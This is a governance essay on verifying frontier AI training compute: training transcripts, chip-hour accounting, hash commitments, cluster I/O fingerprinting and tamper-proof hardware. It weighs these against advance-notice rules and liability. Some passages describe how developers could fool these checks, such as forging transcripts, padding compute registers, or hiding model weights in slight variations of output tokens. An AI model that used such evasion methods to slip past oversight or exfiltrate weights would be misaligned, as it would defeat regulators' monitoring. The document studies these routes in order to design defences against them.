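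If doubts remain, the verifier can investigate the particular organisation, data centre or employees, for example by inspecting more chips or interviewing more staff than would be practical everywhere. Baker and colleagues point out that the inconvenience of an investigation also gives developers a reason to prepare their declarations carefully. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility's stock of material determined again, which takes time and money.

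A more intrusive check would reveal more of the developer's secrets. Tests that normally show only whether a run complied could give a fuller result, and the verifier could eventually read the code itself. Baker and colleagues accept that reading the code would break the promise of confidentiality. That would be a serious loss for an honest developer whose forecast was wrong, so the authority should first try every check that reveals less.

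In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. This would stop a violation on those clusters but not on hidden hardware, and it could be very expensive. If the chance of cheating is 28%, the developer would be honest in almost three out of four shutdowns. A shutdown would make more sense when the suspected run could cause serious harm within days than when the model in question has already finished training.

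The last option is to impose or threaten a partial penalty without conclusive proof. Baker and colleagues propose this to deter a developer from committing a serious violation through a series of small, ambiguous ones. In the invented example, two mismatches would raise the probability of cheating to about 58% and three to about 83%, if the mismatches were independent. But honest mismatches often share a cause. A developer that is bad at forecasting its compute may miss its estimate every time. Before imposing a penalty, the authority should therefore check whether the errors go in both directions or always hide extra computing.

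## Can compute use be explained and checked afterwards?

The reliability of an explanation given after a training run depends on the developer's records. With the right records, a verifier can repeat parts of the run, add up the chips' working time and see whether anything is missing. The developer doesn't have to announce its plans, and the verifier examines what happened instead of a forecast. This is the best argument for after-the-fact explanation, and it is much stronger than the argument for letting an operator answer an official's letter in its own words.

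*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how compute use in large training runs could be explained and checked afterwards. The scheme adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let a developer prove that it had trained a model. Shavit's version is meant to check whether the developer followed rules on training.

### How the scheme works

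1. The chips' firmware, their built-in control software, briefly freezes a chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the data.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run. This contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
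3. Every so often, the developer reports the hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the transcripts that account for them.
4. The verifier picks some chips at random, inspects them for tampering and reads their hashes.
5. The verifier picks segments of the matching transcripts. In a small computing cluster that both sides trust, the developer supplies the original data. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the developer's.
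6. If the results agree, the cluster tests whether the run followed the rules, and reports only whether it passed.

The snapshots link the transcript to the chips that ran the training. Each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, which the settings and data almost entirely determine. To hide a forbidden model, a developer would have to invent a different training history that led to the same numbers.

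The verifier re-runs only samples because repeating the whole job would take as much compute as the original. Small variations in the hardware make even identical runs diverge, so an honest re-run won't match exactly, and the cluster accepts a small difference.

A fragment of weights doesn't show how large a run it came from. The developer therefore needs a transcript for every run on the monitored chips, including small ones that no rule restricts. This is a greater burden than reporting a few large runs, although the transcripts stay with the developer unless the verifier selects them.

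A verifier could use a transcript to learn the total training compute, what kinds of data the developer used, how much of the training was reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and how well the model performs on tests. The transcript would not reveal the run's purpose.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a developer has falsified a share f of the segments in a transcript, and the verifier re-runs n segments chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

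1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2% of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 150 of the segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.98^150).

| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and very little on the transcript's length. A verifier needs about 150 checks whether the run has 10,000 segments or 10 million, so checking a large run need not take much more work than checking a small one.

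The formula holds only if the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose and a re-run always exposes a false one. If a re-run does so only half the time, 150 checks have a 78% chance of catching a false segment instead of 95%. Random checks are also unlikely to catch a lie concentrated in one place. A developer could join segments from two different runs and present them as one run, leaving a single false step where they meet. With 10,000 segments, 150 random checks would find that step only 1.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest testing every segment instead, using a method that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

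The same arithmetic gives the number of chips to inspect. In the imagined data centre with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP over 30 days would need at least 3.8% of the chips. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used in the run would hold at least one. A randomly chosen chip would then have a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting about 63 chips a month would give a 90% chance of finding some.

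A snapshot from the first 10^25 operations does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there and stayed within the rule. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold, though a verifier could compensate by using half the real limit as the threshold for its inspections.

More chips require more inspections. The imagined data centre would need about 770 a year, while Colossus 2 would need about 8,600 if its capacity really consisted of 1.11 million H100s. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

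Faster clusters weaken a deadline for notice, but they do not weaken this check in the same way. Even at peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 115,000 chip-days and produces about 11,500 snapshots, whether it lasts a month on a few thousand chips or a few hours on a million. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time can't lower the chance of detection. However, the verifier may not find the evidence until after the model is in use.

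### Can a developer forge a transcript?

The scheme's weakest part is its assumption that a false transcript would fail the checks. Researchers have already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks. Shavit's version must withstand a stronger opponent, since the developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the training. Shavit presents this as an unsolved problem and does not prove that any set of tests would be enough.

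Some forgeries are easy to prevent. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot contains only a model's random starting weights, from before any training. It could also divide a long run into several short ones and claim that each started from scratch. A rule could prevent both by requiring developers to generate these weights with a known formula, which the verifier could use to reproduce them.

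A developer can also hide a forgery in the training code or data. For example, Baker and colleagues describe code that overwrites the model's weights with results computed earlier and concealed in the data, instead of training the model. A verifier could check that the code has the normal structure of a training program. It could also require a random order for the data, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training examples, as genuinely trained models tend to. The few experiments so far support some of these defences. Requiring a random order doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, which is common in reinforcement learning.

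The verifier has one advantage because the developer has to settle on its transcript without knowing all the tests. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. Secret tests may deter a cautious developer from cheating even if no single test is reliable, but a developer that passed them could not show the public why its result deserved trust.

### Do the chip-hours add up?

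A perfect transcript of one run does not show what the other chips were doing. Compute accounting therefore compares all of an operator's declared work with what its chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe it as keeping a register of the chips' activities, letting a verifier check the entries, and showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Consider a smaller data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips. At Shavit's round figure of 10^15 operations a second for each chip, and 40% utilisation, they perform in 30 days

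10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

Electricity meters on the servers confirm that the chips were active all month, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator submits the following register, shown here with numbers invented for illustration.

| Workload | Compute | Chip-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 6.2×10^24 FLOP | 4.32 million | 60% |
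| Serving customers | 2.1×10^24 FLOP | 1.44 million | 20% |
| Small experiments | 5×10^23 FLOP | 0.36 million | 5% |
| Unexplained | Up to 1.6×10^24 FLOP | 1.08 million | 15% |

Whether the missing 15% matters depends on the rule. It is less than a sixth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it would be enough for a run that the MIRI draft bans. In a data centre ten times larger, the same percentage would exceed the EU threshold too. A rule should therefore limit unexplained compute in FLOP rather than as a percentage.

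Unexplained compute should also be added up from month to month, because a developer can save a model, stop training and resume later. If the developer used the unexplained 15% each month to train one hidden model, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP in the seventh month, although each month's gap would be well below that. Gaps at several data centres working on one model can add up in the same way.

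The difficult part is converting a declared amount of computation into chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the declared operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at the best utilisation an operator could achieve. But utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the code, and either overestimating or underestimating it causes problems.

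Suppose the verifier assumes 40%, but the operator has secretly improved its code and reaches 50%. The training run in the table would then take 3.46 million chip-hours instead of 4.32 million, and the operator could use the spare time for another 1.6×10^24 FLOP without leaving a gap in the register. If the verifier assumes 50% instead, an honest operator that reaches only 40% will appear to have hidden a fifth of the month.

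Power readings could narrow this range, because running a job differently may change the pattern of a chip's electricity use. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could help less efficient operators reach the assumed speed. That would reduce false alarms, though rival states might not want to improve each other's AI training.

An operator can also pad its register by listing the same job twice, or by submitting code full of calculations that don't affect the result and that the operator never ran. The verifier can detect repeated jobs by checking for duplicates. To detect the unused calculations, it has to analyse the code, which Baker and colleagues consider harder.

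Transcripts and compute accounting work better together. Re-running segments of the transcripts shows that the declared jobs were real, and accounting limits how much compute could have gone to undeclared ones. Accounting also makes forgery harder, because fabricating a convincing transcript takes chip time that has to appear somewhere in the register. Neither method covers chips in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

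### Records that stay sealed unless somebody asks

Checking compute use afterwards depends on records that the operator can't rewrite once it learns what the authority suspects. A hash commitment prevents rewriting without requiring the operator to hand over the records up front. The operator runs its record through a standard calculation that produces a short code, called a hash, and sends the authority only the hash. Changing a single character of the record would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly find another record with the same one. If the authority asks for the record months later, it repeats the calculation and checks whether the hashes match.

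A short or predictable record needs protection from guessing. If it contained only a start date, an official could hash every date in the year and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until it discloses the record.

The operator can commit to a record either before or after it uses the compute. If it sends the authority a hash of its March register on 31 March and an official asks about March in November, the official knows that the operator hasn't changed the register to suit the question. If it instead sends a hash of its plan in February, the hash is worth much of what a prior statement would be as evidence, and the plan stays secret unless somebody discloses it. But the authority can't use a plan it can't read to prepare for a training run, so the hash can replace advance notification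 only as evidence.

Forgery is also harder if the developer commits to its settings and training data before the run. Shavit suggests that the chips could log a hash of both at the start. The developer doesn't yet know what the weights will be when a chip takes a snapshot, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. Like the rule on random order, this is difficult to apply when the model generates its own data during training.

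Sealed records suit sampling because a developer can hash each checkpoint and each piece of data separately. If the verifier wants to re-run 150 segments, the developer opens only the records for those segments. It can open them inside the trusted cluster, so the verifier never sees the contents.

A hash lets a verifier confirm that the operator has not changed the record since hashing it, and the authority's receipt shows the latest date on which the operator could have written it. The operator could still have hashed a false record, which the verifier can detect only by checking the contents.

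A hash also doesn't prove that the record is complete. A company that publishes hashed transcripts of its large runs, as Shavit recommends, could still have left some out. An operator could also send hashes of five different plans and later reveal only the one that fitted the evidence. A rule could prevent this by requiring exactly one hash for each data centre every day, even when the chips are idle. The authority would notice a missing hash at once, but not a job that the operator had left out of a day's register.

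A sealed plan also cannot prove what the developer intended. If the plan described the next model as a medical assistant, opening it would prove that the developer had written this before training, but not that it was the real aim.

An operator might also claim to have lost a record, which is harder to judge than a refusal to open it, so the rule should state how long operators must keep records. Each checkpoint can take up terabytes, but Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' prompts and the model's replies would add only about 0.01% to the cost of producing those replies. Keeping this text raises privacy problems, and they suggest deleting it after a short period, perhaps days. An authority that asked for it eight months later could then no longer check it.

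Regulators could add hashes to existing rules without requiring new hardware. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to keep technical documentation. If developers also had to send the AI Office a hash of each version of that documentation, officials who later requested it could tell whether it was written before the request or in response to it.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

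Sealed records can be made more complete if a device, rather than the operator, produces the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes this for all data travelling between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The idea is that a hidden training run is of limited use to its owner if the finished model can't leave the building unnoticed.

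Every cable out of the cluster would pass through a gateway, which would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. Later, an auditor could pick any hash and demand the data it was computed from. The operator would supply the data to a secure facility and show that a declared workload had produced it. Checking 3,200 random hashes would give a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

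Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had built. The operator could confirm that only hashes went to the verifier, and the verifier could confirm that the hashes were correct.

The gateway would also have to stop an operator from smuggling data out in the technical labels on each packet of traffic or in the timing of the packets. It would overwrite the labels with random numbers that both sides had generated together, and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

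A much larger leak is possible through a model's ordinary answers to customers. Because of tiny rounding differences, a re-run may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the auditor has to allow some leeway. An operator could use that leeway to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. In the worst case, where the operator controls all the output and 200,000 chips are all busy producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of the leak. The proposal cites software that DeepSeek released in 2026 as evidence that this is possible in a large commercial model.

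Even a perfect gateway would not reveal work whose results stay inside the data centre. A hidden model could run experiments there and send out only a short conclusion. An operator could leak about 1,000 bits a day, roughly one sentence of text, by pretending that some of its hardware had failed. Fingerprinting therefore works better against exporting a secret model than against using it secretly, and the proposal relies on other checks, such as compute accounting, to detect the computation.

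### Building the check into the hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose checking compute use closer to the chip. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. If anybody tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys the processor uses to sign its reports.

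The processors could combine their readings into a signed statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also confirm that no run above a threshold had taken place on a particular set of chips. This would rule out undisclosed runs of that size on those chips, which neither a hash nor a transcript can do alone. An operator would not have to announce its runs or explain them one by one.

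The same hardware could also enforce prior approval. Petrie and colleagues describe settings under which the chips would not start a large training run unless several states agreed. They also suggest that the second processor might block a chip that had not installed a recent software update. A system that an operator accepted for checking past work could therefore become a licensing system with no change to the hardware. Operators would have good reason to ask who controls the updates before installing the system.

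### Which parts exist?

Hashing is ordinary cryptography that companies use every day. Most of the rest is still at the stage of research or design.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Standard methods and software | Rules on what each record must contain |
| Re-running training segments | Published procedures and some experiments | Tests that can withstand a determined forger |
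| Weight snapshots | Chips that run only approved firmware | Firmware that takes the snapshots, and chips secure enough to rely on |
| Compute accounting | Ways to count chip-hours | Precise estimates of the best achievable utilisation |
| Trusted cluster | Secure data centres for sensitive research | A cluster that rival states would both trust |
| Cluster fingerprinting | Splitters, network taps and devices that clean traffic | A working gateway, and attempts to defeat it |
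| Tamper-proof cases with a second processor | Related security features in some AI chips | A finished design that can resist a state |

The security of the chips is a particular concern. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken hardware security made by leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Designers usually can't repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These problems favour adding separate devices, such as meters and network taps, to existing data centres.

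Some of the missing parts may not take long to build. According to the fingerprinting proposal, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of the tamper-proof case could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but they judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first.

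These designs are meant to catch a hostile state that controls its own data centres and perhaps its own chip factories. A national regulator overseeing companies on its own territory has an easier task because it can send inspectors, question employees and punish false records. It could therefore start with registers, hashes and a modest number of re-runs. Scher and Thiergart argue that even between states, giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

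### Evaluators inside the company

A fixed program could run many of these tests and report only whether the developer passed. This protects the developer's secrets, but the people who write the program have to foresee every trick. Baker and colleagues also consider human auditors, who can design a new test when an earlier result looks odd. The auditors must see intermediate results, however, which may reveal some of the secrets. Rules could limit how much information they receive, or even require volunteer auditors to be physically isolated. AI agents whose memory is wiped afterwards could also adapt their tests, but both sides would first have to trust the agents and the computers they run on.

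Confidential testing has a small precedent. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute ran safety evaluations using confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to let two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. Accounting for every chip-hour is a different task, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the present versions of the hardware.

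Employees can supply what the records leave out, if they can speak without their employer noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send staff to a nearby office run by the verifier, so that employees with something to report would not stand out. Employees could read the declarations about their own work there, on a supervised computer whose screen the verifier could not see. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet about a false register. However, a developer could still confine a forbidden run to a small, loyal team.

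An engineer may also know why the company wanted a particular run, which a training transcript does not contain. Of the methods here, asking the staff comes closest to checking the company's stated purpose, but it works only if they know the real aim and are willing to reveal it.

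## What does advance notice prevent, and what does it cost?

Advance notice prevents harm only if a recipient can change what happens next, and the US and EU rules give officials little power over training itself. The burden of giving notice can be small if the notice is short and the developer can start without waiting for a reply.

### Acting before the harm or paying after it

A government can control a dangerous activity by setting rules in advance or by making those who cause harm pay for it afterwards (liability). Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach is better: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to run.

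Advance notice gives an authority time to require precautions, and an explanation afterwards can help a court decide who should pay compensation. Neither reporting duty by itself makes a developer take precautions or compensates anybody.

The condition about knowledge partly favours liability. A developer knows its code, data and security much better than an official does, so detailed official instructions on how to train a model could easily be wrong. A company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to choose the right precautions itself. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so the developer's advantage is smaller then than it will be later. Officials may also know things the developer doesn't, such as which foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its models. A notice also reduces officials' ignorance, the main reason for distrusting rules made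 in advance.

A developer's ability to pay matters most for very large disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could pay at most $100 billion and that its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution that halved that chance would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so it would be worth taking. But it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $500 million, so liability alone would give the developer no financial reason to take it.

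A developer might also escape a lawsuit because the victims never learn who trained the model, for example if attackers stole it and used it to shut down a power grid. After-the-fact explanation is most useful in this case, because good records could connect the model with a training run and its developer, though they would not help victims collect damages from a bankrupt developer.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than advance rules, because courts become involved only when somebody brings a claim, whereas everybody subject to an advance rule has to follow it. The difference is small for large training runs because so few companies conduct them.

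Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Whether large training runs qualify depends on how much harm a model could do. Someone who expects nothing worse than faulty products could reasonably rely on the courts. The case for acting in advance is strongest for someone who expects harm too great for any company to compensate.

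### Why use both?

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that a government would usually do better with both liability and regulation than with either alone, because each can make up for some of the other's failures. Regulation goes wrong because officials don't know enough about each party's risks, and liability goes wrong because some parties can't pay or never face a claim.

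Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give uncertainty about court decisions as a further reason. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it took too little care. A developer that starts a run in 2026 might have to guess what level of security a court will consider reasonable in 2030. It could do too little in the hope of a lenient judge, or too much for fear of a strict one. Kolstad and colleagues argue that a safety standard set in advance can correct the resulting inefficiency, and that this standard should be lower than it would need to be without liability.

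Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, described parts of this as a conjecture and completed the argument with an additional assumption. The result also concerns standards of care, which a duty to notify does not set. It supports a light rule before training alongside liability only if officials use the notice to check that the developer is taking some minimum level of care.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of AI law in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". Amodei also thinks complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. If a developer could defend itself in court by showing it had filed a two-line notice, the duty to notify might leave victims worse off than no duty.

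### Who could stop a run?

| Scheme | Power to stop a training run | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| US scheme under Executive Order 14110 | None | Ask questions and penalise a failure to report |
| EU's AI Act | No explicit power | Request measures to reduce risk, restrict or recall a model, impose fines |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None | Test models that developers offer |
| California's SB 53 | None | Sue for penalties |
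| MIRI draft treaty | Refuse a run or pause it | Demand changes to the run |

The law firm Dorsey (2024) pointed out that the BIS proposal did not itself restrict any training. A company that reported an alarming plan on time would have complied with the rule.

The European Commission might argue that halting a run counts as a measure to reduce risk, but it would need evidence of danger, and a compute estimate is weak evidence. Under both the US scheme and the EU's AI Act, a run of any size is legal and the developer need not give the run's purpose in the notice, so officials have little basis for objecting. Requiring a statement of purpose would seldom help, because a developer with a forbidden purpose would not declare it.

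If officials can't stop a run, early notice won't keep the model from being created, but they can use it to ask about security and prepare tests, which helps prevent theft, careless internal use or an unsafe release. The European Commission says the AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" with developers during training, which is hard to do if the office doesn't know about the run.

Officials may therefore achieve more by asking for specific safeguards than by demanding a halt. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, similarly wanted the questions in the BIS survey to focus on whether a company had put the right safeguards in place rather than on the idea of a "pause" (SIIA, 2024). But some safeguards take longer to build than the notice period allows, so a developer would have to postpone the run to have them in place from the start.

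### How wrong are the forecasts?

A developer's early estimate can turn out wrong. The developer may abandon a failed run and start again, or extend one that is still improving. Customers may need some of the chips. The developer may also use much more reinforcement learning after pre-training than it planned.

No developer appears to have published a comparison of its compute forecasts with the compute it actually used, so the typical error is unknown. The closest thing to an official figure is the margin in the European Commission's guidelines, which accept any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The guidelines allow this margin partly because some developers have to make the estimate before training is complete. Developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

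With that tolerance, a notice of 2.3×10^25 FLOP could describe a model that ends up anywhere between about 1.6×10^25 and 3.0×10^25 FLOP. A developer that forecasts 8×10^24 FLOP and uses 30% more will unexpectedly pass the EU threshold. For a run the size of Grok 4's, 30% is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, or fifteen times the threshold. An official who found that the chips had done that much more work than the developer had forecast could not assume that the developer had hidden a second run.

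Restarting a run may affect its dates more than its declared size. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, so they would probably exclude an abandoned attempt. In the imagined data centre with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. If it fails after ten days and the developer starts again from scratch, it will finish ten days late and the chips will have performed 1.34×10^26 FLOP, but the model's training compute will still be 10^26 FLOP.

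Reinforcement learning can push a training run's total compute above the developer's forecast. A developer might plan 9×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and a tenth as much reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9×10^25, just below the former US threshold. If the model keeps improving and the developer continues until reinforcement learning has used half as much compute as pre-training, the total reaches 1.35×10^26, 36% above the forecast. Under the EU guidelines, the developer must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples it discards. It may not know how many samples it needs until it sees the results.

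In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that rules on frontier AI assume progress comes from larger pre-training runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. The compute for those answers is not training compute, so even a perfect forecast of training runs would leave it out. Large pre-training runs continue, however, and Anthropic is preparing one now.

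Developers could also disagree about how to count operations. In the Federal Register, BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A developer that counted this as one would report half the compute. SIIA and another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked for a consistent method and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CCIA (2024) also asked BIS to list activities that did not count as training. These changes would make reports easier to compare, but they would not help a developer predict how much reinforcement learning it will want in six months.

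The best reply to the forecasting objection is that developers need a precise compute forecast only near the threshold. A developer planning a run far above it could file a range and correct it if the forecast moves outside that range. For runs closer to the threshold, requiring notification at a lower level of compute would catch most of those that grow unexpectedly.

### Who might learn the secret?

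A competitor could learn from a notice when a company's next model is likely to appear and how much the company is spending on it. A thief could also learn from it when valuable weights will first exist.

Industry groups raised concerns with BIS about the security of reported data in October 2024. CCIA wanted a written description of how BIS would protect the data and a safer way to file than email. SIIA explained that if a company emails an encrypted attachment and sends the password in a second message, anyone who gets into the inbox can read both. It recommended an isolated storage system and referred to recent breaches of government-held information. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that the collected reports could attract hackers working for foreign states.

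The Defense Production Act already offered some protection by forbidding the government to publish such information unless the President decides that keeping it secret is contrary to national defence. The trade groups still wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, though neither law protects the reports against theft.

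The security risk depends mostly on what the reports contain. Under the BIS draft, a company's answers about its security and its red-team results would have been far more useful to an attacker than its short first email. An authority could therefore collect only a run's size and date in advance, and read the security details at the company's offices. A hash commitment would hide even the size and date, but would give officials no early warning.

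Stating a run's purpose would add to the risk for some companies. The run's size reveals that a large model is coming, but an honest and specific statement of purpose might also reveal which market the company intends to enter.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its next run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced the timing of a large training run before it began. He said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends). He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage, and ABC News reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*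 (2026).

January began 32 days after the announcement, so Anthropic gave at least a month's warning, slightly more than the few days to a month that Erben and colleagues' timings would allow. Its competitors, Chinese developers and any government could read the announcement. At least one leading company has therefore judged it acceptable to reveal roughly when a run will start.

Anthropic disclosed less than a useful notice would contain. The passage gives a month but no day, and "at least" allows for a later start. It omits the planned compute, the number and location of the chips, the training data, and any purpose beyond training the next generation of models. An official could not tell from it when the run would end or whether it would pass a particular threshold.

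The announcement also reflects well on Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to what companies would willingly disclose in other circumstances. A company may be glad to announce that it is waiting for safety reasons but much less willing to announce that it is about to start early. This one voluntary disclosure shows that a start date need not be a closely guarded secret, but some other developers might still lose something by publishing theirs.

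The delay also illustrates the forecasting problem. If Anthropic had filed a notice in October for a run in November, the date would have been wrong by at least six weeks. Punishing that error would have discouraged the kind of caution that a safety rule should encourage. A rule could let developers postpone a run freely, since this gives the authority more warning, but require a prompt correction whenever they bring one forward, since this gives it less.

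### How much delay?

Notification need not delay a run. A developer that knows its plan three weeks ahead and has to file two weeks ahead can still start on the day it intended. CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and the extra time would have been a convenience because training could continue in the meantime. If the rule had required prior approval instead, a company that used the extra time would have postponed its own run by another month.

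A minimum notice period can still cause delay if it is longer than developers can plan ahead. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure of passing the threshold one to three weeks ahead. If it could file only then, a 30-day notice period would delay it by 9 to 23 days. Filing a rough plan early and correcting it shortly before the start, as states do for chemicals, would avoid most of this delay.

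Waiting has a direct cost if the chips sit idle. At $30,000 each, the imagined data centre's 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. If they last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million of their value, and two weeks waste about $23 million, less than 1% of the purchase price. The developer would also pay for the building and staff, but it could reduce the loss by using the chips for customers or experiments while it waited.

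A delay may harm a company much more by helping its competitors than by leaving its hardware idle. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Holding up one company for six weeks while its competitor starts could eliminate much of the first company's lead. Delaying every company equally would do less damage, except in competition with developers abroad.

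Notification could also turn into approval in practice, much as critics say the voluntary US review of new models has. A rule could limit this by stating that developers never need a reply from officials to start a run, and by requiring officials to record any request to postpone a run.

### How much paperwork?

CCIA argued that BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies together "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) made the same argument in milder terms, after the Chamber consulted its members. It listed the staff who would have to contribute, including those who run the computing infrastructure, build and test models, forecast customers' demand for compute, and give legal advice. SIIA also said the estimate was too low, but none of the three groups offered its own figure.

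Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would have spent about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs. At $200 an hour, that is about $670,000, or around 0.02% of the cost of the imagined data centre's chips. The objection is stronger if the work falls on a few engineers the company can't easily replace, but total hours don't show whether it does.

All three groups asked for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted one a year, and the other two would have accepted one or two. Less frequent reports, like the six-month filings Anthropic requested, would save time but weaken the warning. Asking fewer questions would reduce the work without weakening the warning. So would requiring a notice only when a developer plans a run, since a company with two large runs a year would file twice instead of four times.

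Reporting also burdens officials. SIIA warned that BIS could receive so much data that the information would become less valuable, and it asked for coordination with other countries' rules to avoid duplicate reports. For instance, a US authority and the European Commission could accept the same compute estimate.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) focused on open-source projects, arguing that volunteers in several countries may have no clear owner for a model's weights and no staff to handle legal duties. This is a good objection to detailed questions about ownership, but a weaker one to a notice of training, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs something like 100,000 H100s for a month, and whoever controls those chips could file the notice. The think tank also preferred thresholds based on performance, but these can't trigger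 a notice before there is a model to test.

### What changes between rival states?

Shavell's conditions give a different result when the developer is in a rival country. A government knows much less about foreign training runs than about domestic ones, and it can't count on a foreign state to pay for a disaster or to accept a court's authority to make it pay. Liability is therefore a poor deterrent, and the case for learning about dangerous runs in advance is stronger. Administrative costs also rise, because neither state would rely on the other's paperwork without some way to check it.

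A government can pass a law that lets it halt a domestic company's training run, but it can halt a rival country's run only through an agreement, pressure or force. Inspectors with the right to refuse a run would solve this in theory, but would also give each side a veto over the other's technology.

Advance notice is also riskier between states than within one. A national regulator can keep a company's notice from its competitors, but in an agreement between states, the notice goes to a competitor's government. That government could use a training run's location to help sabotage it, and its date to decide when to try to steal the weights. The states could leave locations out of the notice and send the details to an international body, but then each would have to trust that body to protect them from the other's intelligence services.

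Advance notice may also change what the other side does. A government that feared a huge secret project might relax if it learned that its rival planned a modest run. If it learned that the run would be five times larger than its own, it might hurry to start a bigger one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government that shares this view would welcome notice of Chinese runs but hesitate to give notice of a delay that might help China catch up.

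Reciprocity can make up for some of the lack of legal force. Each state has a reason to keep filing notices if the other would stop in response to its stopping. But a state that expects one run to give it a decisive lead has little reason to care about its rival's future notices, so reciprocity is weakest for the runs that the rival would most want to know about.
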